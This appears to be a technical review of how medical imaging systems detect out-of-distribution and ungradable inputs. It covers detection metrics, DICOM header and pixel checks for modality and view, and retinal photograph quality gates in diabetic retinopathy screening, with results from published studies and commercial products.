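# Detecting out-of-distribution and ungradable inputs to medical imaging models

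## What counts as an unsuitable image, and how detectors are scored

A medical imaging model, today almost always a neural network, takes in an X-ray, scan, retinal photograph or tissue slide and returns a diagnosis, a score or an outline of some structure. It returns one for nearly any image, including images that no doctor would try to read. Developers therefore add checks that flag unsuitable images, so that the system can withhold its answer, ask for a new image or pass the case to a person. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection looks for images that differ from the data used to train and validate the model in a way that may make its answer unreliable. Other checks look for ungradable images, which are of such poor quality that a trained reader could not make the diagnosis either.

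### Why a classifier always answers

Take a classifier that sorts frontal chest X-rays into "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". Its developers start from training data, thousands of X-rays that each carry one of the two labels, and adjust the network until its outputs match the labels. For every new image the finished network computes features, which are long lists of numbers that summarise whatever in the picture helped to tell the two labels apart. A last layer combines the features into one raw score per class. These raw scores are the logits. A formula called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

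probability of class k = exp(logit k) ÷ (sum of exp(logit) over all classes)

With logits of 4 for pneumonia and 1 for no pneumonia, softmax gives 95% and 5%.

The same network can also process a wrist X-ray, because the arithmetic works on any grid of pixels. It still computes features, logits and two probabilities that add up to 100%, with no option for "neither". Softmax also depends only on the difference between the logits, so scores of −6 and −9 give the same 95% and 5% as scores of 4 and 1. The network could therefore output "pneumonia, 95%" for a wrist that produced very little evidence for either label.

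Images unlike the training data often produce unusual features, but training does not guarantee this. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a cat-dog classifier that receives a picture of an airplane. If the airplane shares the features that separate cats from dogs, the classifier will label it confidently, however little it looks like either. They also trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it images of dogs. The dogs' features overlapped heavily with the cats' because training had not required the network to learn any feature that distinguishes the two.

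Medical image classifiers can also be confident on unfamiliar images, sometimes more so than on familiar ones. In *OpenMIBOOD*, a set of medical benchmarks for OOD detection, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to name the instrument in video frames from gallbladder surgery. On familiar frames that it labelled "grasper", its average softmax probability was 79.07%. On frames of robotic instruments from kidney operations on pigs, which were not in the training data, the average for "grasper" was 94.04%, so a rule that accepted confident answers would have favoured the unfamiliar frames.

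### Three kinds of unsuitable image

Cao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection*, sorted unsuitable inputs into three kinds, according to the stage at which something goes wrong. The first kind, often called foreign images, has nothing to do with the task, such as a wrist X-ray or an MRI scan sent to a chest X-ray model. The second kind shows the right body part but was taken or prepared incorrectly. For example, the film is blurred, the contrast is poor, the patient stands side-on when the model requires a frontal view, or the software has processed the file incorrectly. The third kind is a good image of something missing from the training data, typically a disease. To imitate this kind, they trained on ten chest conditions and held back four others, including pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and an enlarged heart.

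The boundaries between these categories are less clear than the definitions suggest. Cao and colleagues put children's chest X-rays in the "incorrectly prepared" group, although the images were prepared correctly and were unsuitable only because the model was trained on images of adults. Lotfi, Nikouei Mahani and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging with Normalizing Flows*, put such patients in a separate category, population shift.

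General machine learning divides these cases differently, and most papers use its terms. Covariate shift means that the images look different while the possible diagnoses stay the same, for example because of a new scanner, another stain, motion blur or a pen mark. If x is the image and y its label, covariate shift changes p(x), the mix of images, but not p(y|x), the link from image to label. Semantic shift means that a new disease or object class appears. The true label is then not among the training labels, so any label the classifier gives is wrong.

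A second pair of terms, near-OOD and far-OOD, describes how much an image differs from the training data. Near-OOD images closely resemble the training data, such as an ordinary chest film showing a lung disease absent from that data. Far-OOD images, such as a photograph of a street, plainly do not.

### Why authors draw the lines differently

These definitions come from work on photographs of everyday objects, and they fit medical images badly. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, a survey by Hong, Yue and colleagues (2024), illustrates the problem using a model that distinguishes two lung findings on chest X-rays. The model might receive a low-contrast X-ray of a patient with one of the findings, or a CT slice of such a patient. The standard definition treats both as covariate shift, because the diagnosis is among the known classes and only the look of the image has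 changed. Yet the model has a fair chance of classifying the X-ray correctly and little or no chance with the CT slice. Hong and colleagues therefore add a third type, contextual shift, for a wrong modality (the imaging technique) or a wrong body part, and keep covariate shift for changes of view, image quality, acquisition protocol and patient group.

Gutbrod and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they built their brain benchmark, but solved it differently. Their classifier separates people with Alzheimer's disease from cognitively normal people on T1-weighted MRI scans. They also had CT scans of the same people, with the same diagnoses. The change from MRI to CT is strictly a covariate shift, but they classed the CT scans as near-OOD because the classifier depends on shrinkage of brain tissue, which CT shows less clearly than MRI. They do this whenever a change is large enough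 that one would reasonably expect unreliable answers. They kept T2-weighted MRI scans, a milder change, in a group they call covariate-shifted in-distribution.

| Kind of image | Example for a frontal chest X-ray model | In Hong and colleagues' terms | Usual place in Gutbrod and colleagues' scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the task | Wrist X-ray, MRI scan | Contextual shift | Far-OOD, or near-OOD if the link is closer |
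| Wrongly acquired or prepared | Blurred film, side view | Covariate shift | Covariate-shifted in-distribution |
| Correct, but absent from training | Lung disease with no training label | Semantic shift | Near-OOD |

Other papers draw the line between near-OOD and far-OOD differently. Lotfi and colleagues count chest X-rays as near-OOD for a model of abdominal CT slices. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) would count them as far-OOD, because it uses "near" for held-out classes of the same dataset and "far" for a change of modality. *MARVEL* (2026) reserves "far" for everyday photographs and counts even a retinal scan made with a fundamentally different technique as near.

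Some of these differences are only matters of definition, but researchers also disagree about what a good model should handle. *COOkeD* (2025) treats covariate-shifted images as in-distribution because the classifier should be able to classify them, so it counts flagging them as a mistake. Gutbrod and colleagues counter that medical training data are often scarce or restricted for privacy, so a model may never learn to handle a new scanner, and detecting images from that scanner can then be more valuable. Both positions are sensible, for different models. A hospital wants images from a new scanner flagged unless it has tested its model on that scanner.

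Another weakness of "near" is that authors mostly use it to mean "hard to detect". Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, found that closer resemblance can make an input easier to detect. With a skin-lesion classifier, many detectors caught red ink marks, which share the colour of the lesions, more easily than black ones. Readers therefore can't compare near-OOD results from different papers without checking which images each test used.

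### Ungradable is not the same as out-of-distribution

Whether an image is ungradable depends on the image and the diagnosis wanted from it. Whether it is out-of-distribution depends on the image and the training data it is compared with. An image can be either one without being the other.

Clinics produce blurred photographs of the retina every day, so a large training set collected from clinics will contain plenty of them. Hong and colleagues recommend that image quality, like view and protocol, vary across the training data so that the model holds up in practice. A detector that measures distance from such data will pass a blurred photograph even though no one can read it. A quality check will pass a sharp, well-lit photograph that shows a rare disease with no label in the training set. An ophthalmologist could read that photograph, but the model cannot name the disease.

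The two problems also need different data. Developers build a quality check from images that trained readers have marked as good enough or not, whereas an OOD detector needs only the training data, or at most some examples from elsewhere. The remedies differ too, since retaking a photograph may fix blur but won't help a model with a disease missing from its training data. *PROTON* (2026), a detector for models that combine images and text, follows roughly this principle. It requests a new image for covariate shift, and refers cases with other shifts to a specialist or rejects them. Its example of covariate shift is ultra-widefield retinal photography, which shows the same diseases as a standard photograph over a wider field. Retaking such an image helps only if the clinic has a standard camera available.

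Two related terms are also easily confused with out-of-distribution detection. In medical imaging, "anomaly detection" usually means finding disease by its difference from healthy anatomy, which is a diagnostic task. "Uncertainty" means doubt about which label is correct, so a borderline case that divides experts is uncertain even though it is in-distribution. A model can also get a familiar-looking image wrong, which is why some researchers prefer to detect failures directly.

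### Scoring a detector

A detector gives each image a number and flags the image when the number passes a threshold. Suppose that high means unusual, and that five test images have these invented scores:

- unsuitable images: 0.9 and 0.4
- suitable images: 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2

With the threshold at 0.5, the detector flags the images scored 0.9 and 0.6. Sensitivity is the share of unsuitable images that it flags, here 1 of 2. Specificity is the share of suitable images that it lets through, here 2 of 3. Precision is the share of flagged images that are unsuitable, here 1 of 2. If the threshold is lowered to 0.35, the detector also flags the image scored 0.4, which raises sensitivity to 2 of 2 and precision to 2 of 3 but leaves specificity unchanged.

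Precision depends on how common unsuitable images are. Suppose a detector has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 10 of every 1,000 images in a clinic are unsuitable. For every 1,000 images, it flags 9 unsuitable ones and 99 good ones, so only 9 of its 108 flags are correct, a precision of about 8%. On a test set split evenly between good and unsuitable images, the same detector has a precision of 90%. Benchmarks can contain an even larger share of unsuitable images. Gutbrod and colleagues' surgical benchmark compares 427 in-distribution test images with shifted and OOD sets that average 25,350 images, and the same detector's precision there would exceed 99%.

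The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen unsuitable image scores higher than a randomly chosen suitable one, with ties counted as half, as *In or Out?* (2023) explains. The five scores above make 2 × 3 = 6 pairs of one unsuitable and one suitable image. The unsuitable image at 0.9 scores higher than all three suitable images. The one at 0.4 scores higher than those at 0.3 and 0.2 but lower than the one at 0.6. The unsuitable image therefore scores higher in 5 of the 6 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Many papers report AUROC as a percentage.

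Nearly every paper reports AUROC, which summarizes performance across all thresholds, but a working system has to use one threshold, chosen before anyone knows what images will arrive. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, tested ODIN, an early softmax-based detector, on everyday images, with the threshold set so that 95% of familiar images passed. ODIN missed 4% of the images in one unfamiliar dataset, 11% in another and 51% in a third, which held photographs of house numbers. Its AUROC on the house numbers was 0.90, which many readers would call good.

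FPR@95, the false positive rate at 95% true positives, fixes a threshold, but it names two different measurements, depending on which images an author calls "positive". The paper that introduced ODIN, *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), takes familiar images as positive. It sets the threshold so that 95% of them pass and reports the share of OOD images that also pass. Lotfi and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of OOD images and report the share of familiar images wrongly flagged. Lower is better in both versions, so readers can't tell from a results table which one was used. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) points out that studies cite one another and swap the two without comment. Gutbrod and colleagues' description mixes them. It makes OOD images the positive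 class but measures the false positive rate with 95% of familiar images correctly classified, which taken literally would always give 5%, so a reader would have to check the code to find out what was measured.

The two versions of FPR@95 can differ widely for the same detector. Suppose there are 100 familiar and 100 OOD images, and 90 of the OOD images score above every familiar image while the other 10 score below every familiar image. The AUROC is 0.90. If the detector must accept 95 familiar images, it also accepts 10 OOD images, and FPR@95 is 10%. If it must flag 95 OOD images, the threshold has to fall below the score of every familiar image, so it flags all of those too, and FPR@95 is 100%. A similar pattern appears in Lotfi and colleagues' results, where the simplest baseline, the highest softmax probability, has an AUROC of 85.5% and an FPR@95 of 100%.

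### The order of checks

It makes sense to run the fastest and most certain checks first. The system begins by checking whether the file opens, whether its format is accepted and what its header records. *AT-CXR* (2025), a triage system for chest X-rays, accepts DICOM (the standard hospital image format), JPEG and PNG files and strips patient details from the headers before it computes any score. The system then checks modality, body part, view and orientation, which clinicians verify before they read an image. General-purpose AI models have been poor at this step. In *MedObvious* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026), the best of 17 vision-language models, all since superseded, averaged 63.2% on such checks, against 88.4% for a human expert. Image quality should be checked after body part, because a measure of sharpness tuned on retinas is of little use on wrists. The diagnostic model runs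 only after these checks, and its output and features supply further scores. *AT-CXR*, for example, considers the classifier's confidence together with a separate measure of how well the image fits a reference set. Some systems also use a second network to reconstruct the image and measure the reconstruction error. If an image fails any check, the system requests a new image or refers the case to a person. Otherwise, it returns an answer.

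## Checking modality, body part and view before the model runs

### What the header records and how software uses it

Radiology equipment saves its images as DICOM files. Each file contains the pixels and a header, which is a list of fields called tags. The tags can give the modality, the scanner and its settings, the body part, the view (frontal or lateral for a chest X-ray), and short free-text descriptions of the study (the whole examination) and the series (one set of images within it). A CT or MRI study usually contains several series. Many tags are optional. *Medical Image Data and Datasets in the Era of Machine Learning*, a white paper from a 2016 meeting, warns that in practice some are blank or wrong, and that removing patient details from a file can delete tags that software needs later.

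Hospitals use the tags to decide which images go to which model. *Implementation and prospective real-time evaluation of a generalized system for in-clinic deployment* (Hawkins, Olson and colleagues, 2023) describes such a system at the University of California, San Francisco. The scanners sent their images to a router, a program that compared the tags with a set of rules. An X-ray went to the hospital's hip-fracture model if its file type was computed radiography (a form of digital X-ray), its study description was "PELVIS" and it came from one of the chosen machines. A second program then read the tags of the whole examination and picked out the images that the model needed. Neither program used the pixels. During the trial, a staff member spent about a minute per examination looking at every X-ray the model had processed and judging its quality and relevance before two doctors saw the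 results.

### How often the tags are missing or wrong

The body-part tag is often empty and sometimes wrong. It was blank in 59.4% of cases in the archive used in *Building RadiologyNET*, so the developers had to infer the body part by searching other tags for words that indicated it. *A Multi-Model, Pixel-Native Framework for Automated Computed Tomography Series Labeling and Characterization* (Wen, Quinsten and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which body-region information was missing from 32% of series and about 15% of images had false entries. *Large-Scale Integration of DICOM Metadata into HL7-FHIR for Medical Research* attributes some of these errors to staff choosing a preset protocol because its settings suit the patient, even if it was written for a different body part.

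For chest X-rays, the view matters most. Selby, González Solares and colleagues (2025), in *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, checked the series descriptions of 22,274 films. The description named a view for only 56.5% of the films, and for 2.9% of those it would have labelled a lateral film as frontal. A router that relied on this field could not have identified the view for nearly half the films, and would have sent 364 lateral films to a model built for frontal ones.

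Settings the scanner applies itself seem to be recorded more reliably than details that depend on staff. Wen and colleagues found that, of 963 CT series from one German hospital, 0.4% lacked the reconstruction kernel, the filter that makes a CT image smoother or sharper, while 42.9% lacked information on whether the patient had received a contrast agent.

### Wrong images in deployed products

In late 2020, radiology departments across Moscow ran Lunit INSIGHT CXR, a commercial product that looks for ten findings on frontal chest X-rays, on 5,373 incoming studies. In *AI-Based CXR First Reading*, Vasilev, Vladzymyrskyy and colleagues (2023) later excluded 621 of these studies (11.6%) because the images showed a lateral view, a rotated patient or a different part of the body, but they do not say how many had each fault. The software had already analysed these studies because the system chose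 its input by tags. They recommend that such products check the image themselves, whatever the hospital's router does.

A product can also receive the right kind of images but too few of them. A standard mammogram has four views, two of each breast. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* describes a monitoring scheme that counts each month the examinations in which the AI analysed only one, two or three views. If their share exceeds 10%, the monitors advise the developer to investigate.

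Some mix-ups would pass any check of body part or view. GE HealthCare's AW Server, a program for viewing scans, could open the previous patient's examination instead of the one selected, without warning. The fault is described in a recall notice from the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices. If both patients had come for a chest CT, the wrong examination would pass every check described here.

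### Classifiers that read the pixels

The usual remedy for unreliable tags is a small neural network that predicts the modality, body part, view or orientation from the image. It needs labelled examples of every category it can predict. For orientation, developers can make these by rotating and flipping correctly oriented images. For modality, body part and view, they often take labels from the headers, so header errors can enter the training data. Wen and colleagues trained networks on CT studies whose tags were complete and unambiguous, but acknowledge that some labels may still have been wrong. For the final test, they asked three radiographers to label the series without seeing the tags.

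Such a classifier can also learn the wrong cue. Chest films often have text in the corner, and Selby and colleagues found that a network trained on the original films to recognise the projection became less accurate when they removed the text. Networks trained on films without text did well.

A classifier that has only the classes "frontal" and "lateral" will assign one of them even to an image of a wrist. Developers can add a class for everything else, but they then have to collect examples for it, and the classifier may still fail on a kind of image they did not think of.

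### Choosing a series in CT and MRI

Most series in a CT or MRI examination may be unsuitable for a given model. The 200 CT studies in Wen and colleagues' main test contained 2,003 series. Of these, 309 had no image data (dose reports, for example), 214 came from PET scans and 241 were in the wrong plane. Their software, Orchestrate, first locates organs and body regions on the scout image, a quick overview that staff use to plan the scan, and then determines which of them each series covers. Further networks then predict the contrast agent and reconstruction kernel from the pixels.

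Wen and colleagues had the Orchestrate software select series for three purposes, one of which required a contrast-enhanced liver scan with a smooth kernel. Of the 222 series it selected, 217 met the criteria. That figure does not count suitable series that it missed. On 100 CT examinations of the colon from a public archive, the software failed to find a body region on 62 of 175 scout images, so it did not process the matching series further. Failing to select a series is safer than choosing the wrong one, but someone then has to choose by hand.

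Results for MRI depend on what the software has to tell apart. *A clinical neuroimaging platform for rapid, automated lesion detection* uses a program that identifies the type and plane of a brain series from the header alone, with over 99% accuracy. Truong, Dohmen and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Integration of Image and Metadata for DICOM Series Classification*, did much worse with headers alone on 13 kinds of liver series. They report F1, a score that combines precision and sensitivity:

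| Input to the classifier | F1 on liver MRI series |
|---|---|
| Header only | 74.7% |
| Images only | 85.1% to 88.3% |
| Header and images together | 96.7% |

This is probably because types of brain series differ in scanner settings, which the header records well. Several of the liver classes differ only in how long after the contrast injection the scan took place, and can have the same settings.

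Kujawa, Fernández‑Patón and colleagues (2026), in *Automated identification of MRI series using a hierarchical modular machine-learning pipeline*, studied 18,181 series from children with tumours of the nervous system. Their software identified the basic type of series from the tags with 99.4% accuracy. It used one central slice to tell whether the child had received contrast, with 84.1% accuracy. Its most serious weakness as an input check was that it gave an ordinary diagnostic label to 145 of the 260 test series it should have set aside, such as planning images, screenshots and rare types of scan.

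Good results at one hospital may not carry over to another. Truong and colleagues trained their combined method on 82,134 series from several institutions and tested it on the public liver dataset. Performance held up for most classes, but F1 for the portal venous phase, a contrast phase, fell from 80.3% to 65.3%. They suspect that hospitals define some phases differently.

Hospitals can also buy software that corrects the tags. Tariq, Vernooij and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of standardized DICOM labels assigned by a hybrid AI tool*, tested a commercial product that combines rules for the tags with neural networks that read the pixels. Of 299 chest CT series, it labelled the body part correctly in 230 (77%), incorrectly in 13 and not at all in 56. It also labelled the view correctly on all 120 chest X-rays, but all were frontal, so the test does not show whether it would recognise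 a lateral film. The reviewer could see the product's labels while checking them, which may have inflated the results.

### Learning from acceptable images only

Developers train a one-class detector only on acceptable images, so they do not have to collect every kind of wrong image. The detector flags any image that looks unlike the training images, and in principle it can catch an error that nobody foresaw. It will miss wrong images that resemble acceptable ones, and it may flag good images that are rare. Developers still need some wrong images to test it and to choose a threshold.

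Karimi, Farnia and Bae (2025), in *Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Shifts in Chest X-ray Imaging*, built such a detector to find lateral films. They used a generative adversarial network, which consists of two networks trained against each other. A generator turns a list of numbers, z, into an artificial image G(z), and a discriminator learns to tell artificial images from real ones. They trained the pair on frontal films from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of over 370,000 chest X-rays. The generator therefore learned to produce frontal films and nothing else. To check a new film X, the detector proceeds as follows:

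1. It starts with some z and generates an image.
2. It adjusts z step by step to reduce the distance between G(z) and X.
3. When the distance falls to a preset value, the loss threshold, it compares the two images with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. This test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, here those of the values in the two images.
4. If the test gives a p-value below 0.05, it flags the film.

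Accuracy depended heavily on the loss threshold, rising from 82.5% at 0.20 to 92.5% at 0.18 and 97.5% at 0.15. At 0.15, the detector caught 95% of the lateral films and flagged no others. When Karimi and colleagues reversed the task and trained on lateral films, the best accuracy was 92.5%, at a threshold of 0.4.

These figures are hard to rely on because the paper does not give the size of the test set. The percentages imply about equal numbers of frontal and lateral films, but 20 of each, with one lateral film missed, would be enough to produce them. If there were only 20 frontal films, a detector that wrongly flags as many as 14% of frontal films could still have flagged none of them by chance. Karimi and colleagues also describe no separate set of images for choosing the threshold, so the result from the best of five settings probably overstates the method's performance.

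The study compared the detector with two simple methods, one based on image edges (83% accuracy) and one on the brightness histogram (73.5%). A classifier trained on both views would be a more natural comparison, because archives hold plenty of lateral films. A one-class detector would be more useful against unexpected images, but the study tested only the two chest views.

### Whether simple methods are enough

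A much simpler check can work for images that differ more obviously. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), by employees of the medical software company VUNO, tested two ways of separating fundus photographs, the standard colour photographs of the retina, from other images. These included brain MRI scans, chest X-rays, skin photographs, endoscopy frames and other kinds of retinal image. The study used 61,143 images from public datasets, 45,909 for training and internal tests and 15,234 for an external test.

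The simple method computed 39 measurements from each image, such as its colour, its texture, the darkness of its corners and how circular its bright area was. A set of 100 decision trees then used these measurements to classify the image. The other method was ResNet-18, a fairly small neural network. Both reached an AUROC of 1.000 on both test sets. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, accuracy on the external set varied with image resolution, from 98.5% to 99.9% for the simple method and from 99.5% to 100% for ResNet-18.

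A program that rejected every image would have scored 96% on the external test, because only 597 of the images were fundus photographs. The paper describes the external data as unseen, but it lists the skin and endoscopy datasets under both internal and external testing.

The claimed saving in computing time depends on the image resolution and on whether loading time is counted. At the lowest resolution, the simple method took 31 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor and the network took 183, of which 173 were spent loading the image and the model. Without loading, the simple method took 16 milliseconds and the network 10, so a server that keeps the network in memory would gain little or nothing by switching to the simple method. At full resolution, the simple method was slower even with loading included, at 396 milliseconds against 229.

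Simple measurements therefore seem to be enough to keep foreign images away from a model for fundus photographs. They also let developers see why the check rejected an image, for example because it was not round. But they suit only fundus photographs, and the test did not cover pictures taken with handheld cameras or smartphones. A badly blurred fundus photograph could also easily pass, because it is still round with dark corners.

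## Judging whether a retinal photograph can be graded

A photograph can show the intended part of the correct eye and still be too poor in quality to grade. An image-quality gate is a check that rejects such photographs before the diagnostic model runs. Much of the evidence on these gates comes from screening for diabetic retinopathy, a disease in which diabetes damages the blood vessels of the retina and can cause blindness. Screening programmes photograph the retinas of people with diabetes every year or two, and several commercial products now analyse the photographs.

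### What makes a photograph ungradable

The camera photographs the retina through the pupil and the eye's lens. A small pupil lets in too little light and leaves parts of the image dark. A cataract, which is a clouding of the lens, blurs the image. Poor focus, eye movement and a dirty camera lens also cause blur. A sharp photograph can also be ungradable if it shows the wrong field, meaning the wrong part of the retina.

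In England, the NHS Diabetic Eye Screening Programme has rules for whether a photograph can be graded, last updated in March 2026. Staff take two photographs of each eye. One centres on the fovea, the point of sharpest vision, and the other on the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Both landmarks must lie more than two disc diameters from the edge of the image. The grader must also be able to see the third branching of the blood vessels near the fovea and the fine vessels on the disc. The vessels are a test of sharpness because a blur that hides them would probably also hide the earliest signs of retinopathy, which are tiny.

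If the photographs are inadequate, the screener repositions the patient, uses the camera's small-pupil setting, checks that the patient has had the right pupil-dilating drops, and tries to photograph around any cloudy patch. If that fails, a senior grader can book another appointment, refer the patient to a hospital, or arrange an examination with a slit lamp, a microscope for looking directly into the eye.

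Dilating the pupils with eye drops can fix many failed attempts at retinal photography. Tran, Estevez and colleagues (2025), in *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy*, describe a US trial at primary-care clinics where most of the staff had never photographed a retina. The success rate was 90% at the first attempt and 97% when staff could dilate the pupils if needed.

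Graders in England look at every set of photographs, however poor. If they can see signs of serious disease, they give the patient a disease grade. They use the grade "ungradable" only when the visible part of the retina shows no disease, mild disease or stable treated disease. An automatic gate that stops a poor photograph before the diagnostic model runs loses any signs of serious disease in it. The clinic may still refer the patient, but it won't know that the case is urgent.

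### How a quality model learns from human labels

A quality model is a classifier trained on photographs that people have sorted into groups such as "good", "usable" and "reject", so its judgments reflect those people's standards.

In *The German National Cohort*, Roa, Beuse and colleagues (2026) ran four freely available quality models on 203,493 photographs, taken without eye drops, of 48,460 adults in a long-term health study. Five experts graded 100 of the photographs. The last column of the table gives the correlation between each model's scores and the experts' average grade, where 1 means an identical ranking.

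| Model | Form of its output | Photographs accepted | Correlation with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundus Image Toolbox | Score from 0 to 1 | 76.6% | 0.89 |
| AutoMorph | Good, usable or reject | 75.9% | 0.88 |
| VascX | Good, usable or reject | 74.4% | 0.80 |
| RetiRatey | Separate scores for macula, disc and vessels | 87.1% | 0.54 |

Three of the models accepted about three quarters of the photographs. AutoMorph and VascX were trained on the same labelled collection, so the similar rates are weaker confirmation than they would be from independently trained models. RetiRatey accepted the most photographs and agreed least with the experts. VascX rejected 52,078 photographs, about twice as many as RetiRatey, and only 68.2% of the photographs passed all four models. A study that reports the share of "gradable" images should therefore name the model and the cut-off it used.

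The acceptance rate also varied with participants' age and between the two eyes. Among participants under 40, 80% to 90% of the photographs were gradable, compared with 40.8% in the oldest group. All four models accepted a central photograph of the right eye for 81.3% of participants and of the left eye for 74.9%. Staff photographed the right eye first, and the flash probably made the left pupil shrink before they photographed that eye.

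### Software that accepts unreadable photographs

In *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues (2026) tested the commercial product RetinaLyze at ten Danish general practices. Practice staff took the photographs without eye drops. The software returned green for no signs of retinopathy, yellow or red for some signs, and grey for insufficient quality. An eye clinic later photographed the patients' eyes again with dilated pupils, and eye specialists graded those photographs to provide the correct answer.

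The software did not return grey for any photograph. Two people with long experience of judging retinal photographs also rated them, and Krogh and colleagues classed a photograph as ungradable if either person did. This gave 68 ungradable photographs (18.6%). The two people agreed on 89.2% of all the photographs, so they disagreed on about 40, more than half of the 68. The software accepted nearly 30 photographs that both people rejected.

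The accuracy analysis covered 336 photographs. The software flagged 14 of the 19 eyes with retinopathy, a sensitivity of 73.7%. Without the ungradable photographs, it flagged 12 of 15, or 80%. The increase comes from removing four diseased eyes, two of which the software had flagged. The 95% confidence interval for the 80% figure is 52% to 96%, so the study can't show how much a working quality gate would help.

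RetinaLyze is also an old type of software. It has been on sale since 2013, uses a support vector machine (a simpler method than a neural network) and looks only for red spots on the retina. Blur can hide them, and the software treats a photograph without visible spots as healthy. Consistent with this, it returned green for 58 of the 62 ungradable photographs in the analysis (94%) and for 233 of the other 274 (85%), although retinopathy was about equally common in both groups.

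Staff knew the software was supposed to detect poor photographs, and a few relied on it instead of judging the quality themselves. An automated quality check that never rejects a photograph can therefore do harm, because people look less carefully when they believe software is checking for them.

An Indian study found nearly the same problem in another product. Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, compared three commercial products and installed the best of them at a health centre in Punjab. Human graders judged 50 of 686 eyes ungradable. The software accepted 46 of these, including all 21 that had a cataract. Patients with a cataract may need to see an eye doctor about it, whatever the state of the retina.

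Summary statistics can hide such a failure because most photographs are good. The software and the graders agreed on image quality for 640 of the 686 eyes (93%). Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, should reveal the failure. Duggal and colleagues report a kappa of 0.69 for image quality, but their counts give about 0.14.

### When the software rejects a quarter of patients

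IDx-DR was the first autonomous system for detecting diabetic retinopathy to gain approval in the United States. In *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026) used it on 875 patients at a diabetes hospital in Karlsburg, Germany. Staff could not obtain photographs from 92 patients (10.5%), and the software rejected the photographs of another 228 (26.1%). The remaining 555 patients received a result.

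Most of the rejected photographs seem to have been poor. Hunfeld and colleagues asked ophthalmologists to grade the same images. Of all the images, 5.1% could be graded by the ophthalmologists but not by IDx-DR, and 2.8% by IDx-DR but not by the ophthalmologists. *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* (Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar finding from 1,716 patients at the same hospital, probably including many of the same people. IDx-DR produced a result for 1,145 patients, and an ophthalmologist working from the photographs could grade 1,217, only 72 more.

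The procedure explains much of the high rejection rate. Staff did not use pupil-widening eye drops, which can dangerously raise eye pressure in some patients, and the study did not allow them to retake photographs the software had rejected. Pupil size had a large effect. Of the 141 patients whose pupils were measured, IDx-DR could analyse only 32% of those with pupils under 3 mm. Practice also helped. The share of one medical student's patients whom the software could not analyse fell from 46.9% on the first day to zero on the fourth, then rose to 18.8% after a break of more than six months. In the product's original US trial, published in 2018 as *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, the software prompted staff to use eye drops when needed, and 96.1% of participants had photographs of sufficient quality.

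Two products can still treat the same photographs very differently. Poschkamp and colleagues also ran RetCAD, which scores each image's quality from 0 to 100 and recommends referral below 25. It flagged 120 patients for poor quality, whereas IDx-DR rejected 438. RetCAD's cut-off may be too low, because among 260 eyes whose quality an ophthalmologist rated, the uninterpretable ones had an average RetCAD score of 32, which is high enough to pass. Unlike IDx-DR, RetCAD still gives a disease score for the images it flags, so signs of serious disease in a poor photograph are not lost.

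A better example of overly strict software comes from an early deployment at nine clinics in Thailand, reported in 2022. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy*, a trade-magazine review, reports that 8% to 39% of images were rejected for quality and mentions poor lighting. Tran and colleagues note that the software judged more images ungradable than retina specialists did. Specialists checked 602 of the images that had led to a referral and agreed with the referral for 387 (64%).

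### Eight products on the same English photographs

Differences in patients, cameras and pupil dilation make these studies hard to compare. In *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by running eight commercial products on the same photographs, taken at 201,438 screening visits in north-east London in 2021 and 2022. Staff had dilated the patients' pupils, and human graders gave 5,622 visits (2.8%) a final grade of "ungradable". The rate was 6.8% for visits by people aged 75 or over and 0.6% for visits by people aged 30 to 44.

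The main paper does not say how often each product flagged the ungradable visits, but its tables make it possible to work this out. They give the share of positive results among visits with referable disease, meaning retinopathy serious enough to need a specialist's attention, both with and without the ungradable visits. There were 24,479 visits with referable disease, or 30,101 with the ungradable ones added. For the Belgian product MONA, the calculation is:

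- referable and ungradable visits together: 75.2% of 30,101 = 22,636 positive results
- referable visits alone: 84.2% of 24,479 = 20,611 positive results
- ungradable visits: 22,636 − 20,611 = 2,025 positive results, or 36% of 5,622

The same calculation gives 96% for EyeArt, an American product. The appendix by Rudnicka and colleagues lists 36.2% for MONA and 95.9% for EyeArt, confirming both results. In the table below, "about" marks figures calculated by the subtraction.

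| Product | Positive results on ungradable visits | Positive results on visits with no retinopathy |
|---|---|---|
| EyeArt | 95.9% | 26.4% |
| NEC | 83.7% | 61.4% |
| EyeCheckup | 77.0% | 50.6% |
| Artelus | 64.9% | 38.9% |
| OphtAI | about 56% | 13.2% |
| Retmarker | about 56% | 18.2% |
| Remidio | about 51% | 8.6% |
| MONA | 36.2% | 4.3% |

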